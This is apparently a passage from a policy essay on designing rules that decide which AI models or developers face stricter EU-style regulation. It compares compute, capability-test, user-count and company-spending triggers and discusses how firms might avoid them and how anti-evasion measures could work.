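A provider could make its model do worse on the tests, or run them in a way that does not bring out the model's full ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- The regulator specifies exactly how to run each test.
- Providers may not train a model on the test questions, whether to raise its score or to lower it. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could reveal violations.
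- The regulator can keep some questions secret.
- If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the same method, its result replaces the provider's.

They also expect reputation to help, because customers avoid models with low scores. This is probably true of a large drop, but a model near the threshold needs only a small one. In their trial, Mistral Large scored 0.942, just below GPT-4o's 0.993. Nothing suggests that Mistral held it back, but the gap is equivalent to a small difference on GPQA-diamond alone:

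(0.993 − 0.942) ÷ 3.27 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

Few customers would notice that. The regulator might not either, since its own result has to be substantially better to replace the provider's.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would also test models in stages to save money. Under their illustrative figures, a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. This would spare small developers the expensive programming tests, but a low score on that one benchmark would be enough to avoid designation.

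It can also be hard to tell deliberate failure from a mistake. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best models of its time, came third from last in the trial because it repeatedly ran out of space before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues recognized the problem, but a regulator that saw only the score might not. Tests in which a model works as an agent are the hardest to standardize, because the result depends on the tools the model gets.

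General benchmarks can miss a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at something harmful. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a second trigger based on tests for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The paper would reserve the most expensive tests for models that are already fairly capable or that companies will use in high-risk settings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly raises the possibility of one threshold for general capability and others for specific risks.

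These safety tests are less mature than general benchmarks, and they create a worse incentive. Developers already run general benchmarks to advertise their models. But *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that if finding a dangerous ability brings stricter rules, a developer has a reason not to look for it. Regulators still learn about many of these abilities from developers.

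### Counting users

A user count would identify the most popular models, which may have ordinary capabilities. Under the AI Act, a model can present systemic risk through its reach as well as its capabilities, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, edited by Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025), proposes a way to measure reach. The study focuses mainly on bias. A chatbot with a slight political slant has little effect on one person, but it could shift public opinion if tens of millions of people used it. Wide use alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though, according to the study.

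It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, so someone who reads an article that the model wrote does not count. Every company that gives enough people access to general-purpose models would report monthly figures for each one, even if another company developed it. The figures would cover:

- registered users who sent more than a set number of requests
- internet addresses that did the same without registering
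- customers who connected their own software to the model through an API, or application programming interface

The proposal has two thresholds. A company would have to report its user numbers once its models had perhaps a few thousand users in total, which would probably cover hundreds of companies, according to the study. The Commission would then add up the reported users for each model, and the total would count toward designation only above a much higher threshold, probably in the millions. Because nobody knows how many people use most models, companies would start reporting several months before the Commission set the thresholds.

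The study rejects easier ways to count users. Downloads and internet searches show whether a model is popular but not how many people use it, and companies can inflate some of these figures. Surveys would not work either, because many people do not know which model they are using.

A developer's user count can leave out people who use its model through other companies' products. Suppose a developer's chatbot has 2 million monthly users in the EU, and 5,000 businesses use the same model through its API. The developer would report 2,005,000 users, counting each business as one. If one of those businesses uses the model in an app with 3 million users, the true total is about 5 million.

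The study addresses this by having the app's owner report its users too. This works for large apps but not for very small ones. If another 2,000 businesses each had an app with 1,000 users, they could add 2 million people without any of them reaching the reporting threshold. Someone who used the same model through two apps would also count twice. The study expects double counting to have a negligible effect, but a company slightly above the threshold would surely contest the double counting, much as Zalando disputed its user count.

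A developer could also keep each count low by dividing its users among several similar models, or by replacing a model with a new version before it gained too many users. This would be easy if the Commission counted every version separately. Counting related versions together would help, although regulators would then have to decide which were related. The study does not address whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

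User counts do not help as a trigger when a danger needs only one user. A model that could help design a weapon is dangerous even with a hundred users, and the regulator would have no count until after the model is released.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argue that a law should single out companies rather than models. Their sample trigger would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Including planned spending avoids the delay built into the state laws' revenue tests.

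They argue, in part, that rules about individual models deal poorly with risks that do not belong to any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method from a company with poor security. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A company might run hundreds of small models together, none of them above a compute threshold.

They also think regulators will find it increasingly hard to tell one model from another. Suppose an AI model in the stricter tier discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model inherits the old one's status. A company-level rule avoids this question because it covers the developer either way, and the developer can report regularly on everything it is building.

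Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators supervise a whole bank because its products can quickly become risky if it is badly run, whereas they can approve drugs individually because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. The bank analogy fits well for a company that constantly updates its models and controls how people use them. It fits less well for one that publishes a model's weights, since the company then no longer controls the model.

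*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that general measures of company size could miss small developers with influential models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. Even OpenAI and Anthropic could look small if regulators counted employees. Such measures could also catch huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids the last problem by counting only spending on AI, but it does not solve the first. They concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the most advanced ones, and that they have no very good answer to this. Distillation makes that spread more likely because it lets a small company build on work that a larger one paid for.

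Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that regulators should use revenue because a model's costs are too hard to assign. In an extreme example, they estimate that the final training run for one model, which DeepSeek built on top of Meta's Llama, probably cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind it, including Meta's, may have cost close to $1 billion. They write for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, and start-ups with little revenue would benefit from a revenue threshold.

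Their objection is stronger against a threshold based on each model's cost than against one based on a company's total spending, because a company knows what it spent even if others contributed to the model. But a developer that builds cheaply on someone else's expensive model would stay below a spending threshold, however capable the result.

If the trigger were research spending or total compute, a developer could try to stay below it by dividing its research spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, evasion would be obvious. I find this convincing for splitting up spending but less so for relabeling it, because a company could describe some of its research as product development, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

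A threshold based on a company's total compute would be harder to avoid by relabeling work, because every use of its chips would count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that narrower definitions let developers leave out large parts of their work, and a company-wide total would avoid this problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that AI companies probably already track their compute closely to control costs, and that the main difficulty is sorting it by use.

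Cloud companies could independently check developers' compute figures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits in which cloud companies would report each customer's total compute twice a year, supported by billing records. But a developer with its own data centers would have no outside supplier to confirm its figures.

The drawback is that total compute includes serving customers. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for a year, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% of that peak:

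10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

The total is the same whether the company trains a frontier model or only uses someone else's model to answer questions. To exclude the second company, a regulator would have to separate training from use, which would bring back some of the disputes the simpler measure was meant to avoid.

### How the triggers compare

*The California Report* recommends asking when a quantity becomes known, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. The table applies similar questions to all four triggers. The entries in its manipulation column are largely predictions.

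| Trigger | Available before release? | Verifiable? | Cost of manipulation | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, even before training | Poorly; developers report their own figures | Low near the threshold, high for the largest models | Misses efficient models and includes outdated ones |
| Capability tests | Yes, but only once the model is trained | Well, if the regulator can run the tests itself | Low near the threshold, higher for models far above it | Misses dangers that the tests do not cover |
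| User counts | No | Partly; companies hold the data | Low if each version counts separately, otherwise high | Misses dangerous models with few users |
| Company size, by AI research spending | Yes | Partly; auditors can check totals but not easily what counts as AI research | High for splitting a company, lower for relabelling costs | Misses small but capable developers |

The rating for compute reflects how regulators currently collect compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to verify developers' figures.

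Only thresholds based on compute or company size can require a developer to protect a model from theft before training ends. Capability tests come too late for that, but they are the best way to identify capable models, such as DeepSeek-V3, that fall below compute thresholds.

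## Designing designation rules that are hard to manipulate

Firms have some room to avoid designation whether a rule uses compute, capability tests, user counts or company size. How much depends on the rest of the rule, including when regulators measure, what they count together and who has to prove what.

### Measuring over a period

A bank that reports a daily average cannot lower its score by shrinking for a few days in December. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms to average their monthly users over six months.

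Training compute does not need to be averaged over time, because it only accumulates. The closest equivalent to window dressing would be releasing a model just below the threshold and training it further afterward, but the EU guidelines already count that later training. Averaging would matter more for revenue. California's test uses revenue from a single calendar year, so a developer with slightly more than $500 million could get below the threshold by pushing a large contract from December into January.

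Averages, however, respond slowly to growth. A developer with revenue of $100 million, $300 million and $1 billion in three successive years has an average of only $467 million. Averages therefore work better for quantities that fluctuate than for ones that grow quickly.

### Taking smaller steps

All four of the AI Act's extra duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, which gives a developer near the threshold a strong reason to stay below it. Lawmakers could instead require incident reporting and security measures at 10^25 and add evaluations and risk assessments at a higher threshold. Security should start at the lower threshold because a stolen model cannot be recovered, whereas an evaluation can still be done later.

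The evidence for smaller steps is weak. American regulators split their tier for large banks into four and loosened the rules at the same time, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes. Each step is also another threshold for firms to stay below and for regulators to police.

### Counting related companies and models together

Firms can split themselves or their products to stay below a threshold. California blocks the simplest version of this by adding up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. Deciding which AI models to count together is harder.

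Pistillo and Villalobos describe how California's vetoed SB 1047 would have partly addressed evasion through modified models. Under the bill, a copy of a covered model remained a "derivative" if someone left it unchanged, combined it with other software or fine-tuned it with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. Heavier fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million produced a new covered model. The bill applied in both cases. But these rules covered only models derived from one already above the threshold, so they did little about a developer that started with a model below the threshold and built on it.

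A broader rule would also give a student model the status of its teacher. This would put some harmless models in the strictest tier, such as a tiny model that runs on a phone but was distilled from the developer's best one. The rule is reasonable only if the developer has a quick way to show that the student is much weaker than its teacher.

### Anti-evasion clauses

Lawmakers cannot foresee every technique, so some laws let regulators look past an arrangement that firms designed to avoid them.

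Under the Dodd-Frank Act, FSOC can normally designate only companies whose business is at least 85% financial, so a large lender could escape designation by merging with a manufacturer. Section 113(c) lets FSOC place the financial part of such a company under Federal Reserve supervision if it finds that those activities could threaten financial stability and that the company is set up or run to evade the law. FSOC needs the usual two-thirds majority, and the company can ask for a hearing and sue. The Federal Reserve can require the company to move its financial activities into a separate holding company, but does not supervise its other businesses. There is no public record of FSOC using this power.

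Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act is narrower than FSOC's anti-evasion power and probably easier to apply. It forbids companies to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" their services to get around the numerical thresholds. If a company does so, the Commission can still designate it by treating the pieces as one service and applying the ordinary test, whereas FSOC must prove a threat as well as evasion.

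The AI Act has no similar clause for its compute threshold. One modeled on Article 13 could forbid developers to divide training among companies or models in order to stay below 10^25 FLOP. Purpose would be hard to prove, because distilling a model to cut costs involves the same steps as distilling it to avoid the tier. But a clause that ignored purpose would penalize efficient training. The clause would work best against arrangements with no plausible commercial use, such as moving half a training run to a shell company.

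An anti-evasion clause also needs a penalty. Suppose avoidance saves a developer €2 million a year, and the Commission has a one-in-ten chance of detecting it each year. If the only consequence is being moved into the tier where it already belonged, the developer loses almost nothing by trying. A fine larger than the savings would leave it worse off if caught.

### A presumption with a backstop

The AI Act presumes that models above a numerical threshold belong in the higher-risk tier, and it also lets the Commission designate models on its own initiative (ex officio). The presumption puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the model best. A similar presumption helped the Commission in its case against ByteDance, while FSOC had none in its case against MetLife. Ex officio designation makes it riskier for companies to stop just below the threshold, because the Commission can still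 designate their models. Erben and colleagues add that this power means regulators don't have to lower the threshold for everyone whenever a small model turns out to be dangerous.

Under the presumption, a provider may have to notify the Commission before training starts, when there is no model to test. Erben and colleagues concede that a rebuttal is difficult at that stage, and suggest that the provider compare its planned design with existing models. The Commission could give a provisional answer based on that comparison and a final one after testing. It should also have a deadline for answering, since a provider must meet all the duties while it waits. Meeting the deadline would take staff time, and the Commission would have to decide what happens to a rebuttal it fails to answer.

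The backstop deters only firms that expect the regulator to use it. FSOC has not designated a company in over a decade, and the Commission has not announced the designation of any AI model. The Commission could make the backstop more credible by routinely testing popular models that fall just below the threshold. It could also publish which test results would prompt a review, though developers might then aim to score just below those too.

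### Leaving the tier

If a firm can leave a designation as soon as it falls below the threshold, it benefits from even a brief dip. The 2019 rules for large American banks prevent this. A bank enters the lowest of the four categories when its average assets over four quarters reach $100 billion, but it leaves only after four straight quarters below that figure. Section 117 is stricter because it uses a bank's size on a past date.

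A tier that depends on judgment needs a different safeguard. FSOC removed AIG's designation partly because it had changed its estimate of how policyholders would behave. A rule could allow such corrections if the regulator published the old and new estimates side by side. That would be better than requiring the regulator to identify a change at the company itself, which would keep companies designated by mistake in the tier.

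An AI model's training compute never falls, so a developer seeking to have a designation lifted would have to show that something else had changed. Erben and colleagues point out that a risky model may become less risky as society builds defenses, sometimes with the help of other AI models. That is a better reason for lifting the designation than the arrival of stronger models, which does not make an old one less useful to an attacker. Withdrawing a model from sale can also be a real change, but not if people have already downloaded it.

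Leaving the tier should not be too hard, though. GE Capital cut its short-term funding partly to get out of the tier. A firm that can never leave lacks that incentive to become safer and has a strong reason to fight designation.

### Updating the threshold

Bank thresholds go out of date slowly. EconoTimes reports that the Federal Reserve is preparing a proposal to adjust the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years, and that some of these have not changed in four decades. *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026) reports on a Senate bill that would also index bank thresholds.

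For the G-SIB surcharge, the Federal Reserve would adjust banks' scores for growth in the US economy, including inflation, averaged over three years. It would make no adjustment when that average is negative, because raising scores in a recession could make the recession worse. It also asked for comments on using consumer prices instead. Consumer prices usually rise more slowly than that measure of growth, so using them would give banks higher scores.

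Updating thresholds every five years would be far too slow for AI. If the economy grows by 5% a year including inflation, it grows by 28% relative to a fixed bank threshold in five years. The compute used for the largest AI models grew four- to fivefold a year until 2024, and even fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 in five years.

It is not obvious which way a compute threshold should move. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. Suppose that trend and the growth in compute have both continued since the EU agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Three years later, the threshold should be:

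| Aim | Calculation | Updated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Catch models as capable as those at 10^25 FLOP in 2023 | 10^25 ÷ 2^4 | about 6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Stay equally close to the largest models | 10^25 × 4^3 to 10^25 × 5^3 | about 6 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |

The two answers differ by a factor of at least 1,000, so regulators have to decide what purpose the threshold serves before they can update it.

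Erben and colleagues choose the second aim and want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In 2025 they recommended raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They thought the lower threshold would catch many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and more models than the AI Office could examine. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

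They would have the regulator review the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient training has become. A permanent expert staff would follow developments between reviews and could call an early one. Because the largest training runs roughly double in size every six months, each new threshold would have to allow for growth until the next review. Training takes two to six months, so the regulator would also publish the range in which it expected future thresholds to fall.

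Developers could still try to manipulate the updates. Erben and colleagues considered a formula that would set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. The formula would leave little room for lobbying, but a leading developer could move everyone's threshold by disclosing or hiding its largest run. If reviews were scheduled instead, developers could time their training around them.

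An early draft of SB 1047 covered any model trained with enough compute to match the expected performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As algorithms improved, the rule would have covered models trained with less compute, without anyone having to change the number. But developers would have had to work out what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, and the final bill dropped the rule.

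### Checking the figures

None of this helps if developers report false figures. Erben and colleagues distinguish providers that underreport compute from those that do not report a training run at all.

Comparing the size-based and chip-based estimates could reveal underreporting. A difference of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of a violation. Because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, the comparison would expose large underreporting but would miss a provider that reported 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^25.

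Electricity use offers a third estimate. If 4,000 chips each need 1 kilowatt, including cooling, a 69-day training run uses about 6.6 million kilowatt-hours. Records showing 25% more would suggest 25% more compute, or less efficient chips. But all three estimates rely on the provider's own records, and a determined provider could falsify them consistently.

Cloud companies' records give an independent upper limit on the size of a training run, though a developer could split the run among several companies. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand such records. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud company for the records to prove that they have complied.

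Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about a model close to the threshold, because employees know which estimate the company believes. They may also know why the company stopped training when it did, which the Commission would have to prove under an anti-evasion clause. The AI Act already applies the EU's general whistleblower protections. Erben and colleagues propose adding secure, anonymous channels for staff at AI developers and cloud companies. This is one of the cheapest measures available, but it depends on someone coming forward.

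To find an unreported AI training run, regulators must first work out who could have carried it out. They could map large computing clusters using company announcements and chip sales, with satellite images or power consumption as a last resort. President Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second.

A threshold that high would miss many clusters that matter in the EU. The hypothetical 4,000-chip cluster has a peak speed of only 4 × 10^18, which is 25 times lower. At 40% of peak speed, the number of chips needed to reach a threshold in 120 days (about 10^7 seconds) is roughly:

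10^25 ÷ (10^7 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2,500 chips

Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time takes 25,000 chips. Far fewer organizations have that many, so a higher threshold would also be much easier to enforce. But even a complete map of the chips would not show what they were being used for, since the same cluster can train a model or serve customers.

Regulators can also look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This might reveal a hidden training run, but an honest developer with a better method would show the same pattern. Chips that securely record the computations they run could show which explanation is right, but the technology did not exist in 2025 and would need worldwide cooperation. Erben and colleagues conclude that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new legal powers or international agreements.

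### One model under two rules

For the earlier hypothetical model, the size method gives 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware method gives 1.2 × 10^25. The table uses this model to compare the present EU rule with a possible redesign that keeps the threshold at 10^25.

| | Present EU rule | Redesigned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the Commission | Only if the model meets the capability condition | A short report from 5 × 10^24 FLOP, with both estimates and any related models |
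| Figure that counts | The provider can use 9.6 × 10^24 | The geometric mean, 1.07 × 10^25 |
| If the teacher is in the tier | The teacher's training does not count | The student takes on its teacher's duties |
| Who must prove its case | The Commission | The provider |
| Duties just above 10^25 | All four | Security and incident reports |
| Deliberate avoidance | No specific rule | A fine |
| Exit | No right to reassessment for models that entered through compute | Release if the provider shows at a regular review that the risk has fallen |

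This model could be an ordinary one, far less capable than the best models, or it could be distilled from a frontier model and almost as capable as that model.

Under the current rule, both models will probably stay outside the tier, although the distilled one legally belongs in it if it matches the most advanced models.

The redesigned rule designates both models but, unlike the present rule, treats them differently. The ordinary model has two duties and can lose the designation once its provider submits benchmark results. The distilled model has all four duties unless its provider can show that it is much weaker than the model it was distilled from.

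The drawback is that the ordinary model's provider has to do paperwork because its figure is 7% above the threshold, which is well within the margin of error. The next provider may aim for 8 × 10^24 on both estimates. But it would still have to report the model and name any teacher, so it could not hide a strong student this way.

If the Commission also raised the threshold to 10^26, the ordinary model would be far below it, and its provider would have had no reason to limit training compute. The distilled model would still be in the tier if its teacher was above the new threshold. Other developers might then stop at 9.6 × 10^25, but a company that can afford to train such a large model can more easily afford to comply.

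### Discretion and precision

When a regulator decides case by case, a firm cannot avoid designation by staying just below a threshold. But the regulator has to justify every decision, and a new government can stop designating firms. FSOC lost to MetLife in court and released the other three companies it had designated. Case-by-case decisions are also slow. FSOC took 17 months to designate MetLife, and an AI model may be several generations out of date in that time.

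Precise rules are faster and cheaper to apply, easier to defend, and keep working when the regulator loses interest. The $50 billion bank threshold, for example, lasted until Congress changed it by law. But precise rules also show firms exactly which limits to stay under, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800. They shift lobbying to the details as well. In Volkova's account, a single term in the surcharge formula divided the largest American banks. Updating the rules can give firms another chance to influence them. Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reports that the Federal Reserve plans to revise its thresholds so that tougher standards start at larger banks.

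The most promising compromise is to let a number decide ordinary cases and use judgment for exceptions in both directions. Court cases would then involve a few unusual firms, and a regulator that stopped using its judgment would still have the numerical tier. The AI Act already has this structure. Its main weaknesses are in the details, especially that providers can choose which estimate to use and that there is no deadline for rebuttals or schedule for updates.

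### When to accept avoidance

Some firms avoid designation by reducing risk, which is what the rules are meant to achieve. GE Capital left its tier by becoming much less dangerous, and a developer that trains a less capable model to stay below a compute threshold has also reduced the risk. Regulators should make this kind of avoidance easy.

Other forms of avoidance reduce risk very little but also do little harm. A model trained with 4% less compute than the threshold is almost as risky as one at the threshold, but a model at the threshold is usually among the least capable in the tier. Failing to designate a distilled model that performs like one trained with ten times as much compute is a much bigger loss, so regulators should concentrate on such models.

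Closing every gap can also cost more than it is worth. Suppose 50 models fall between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, five of them because their developers wanted to avoid the tier. Suppose also that the full duties cost €2 million per model. Halving the threshold from 10^25 FLOP would cost developers €100 million, or €20 million for each avoider caught, and some developers would then stop training just below the new threshold. Requiring only a €20,000 report on each model would cost €1 million, and the Commission could use the reports to choose which models to examine.

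The main argument against tolerating models just below the threshold is that it is unfair to firms that comply. If a developer avoids the tier and charges less as a result, its competitors have a reason to do the same. Regulators could tolerate a few such models and still track their number, because a growing cluster would suggest that obligations increase too sharply at the threshold or that the threshold is in the wrong place.
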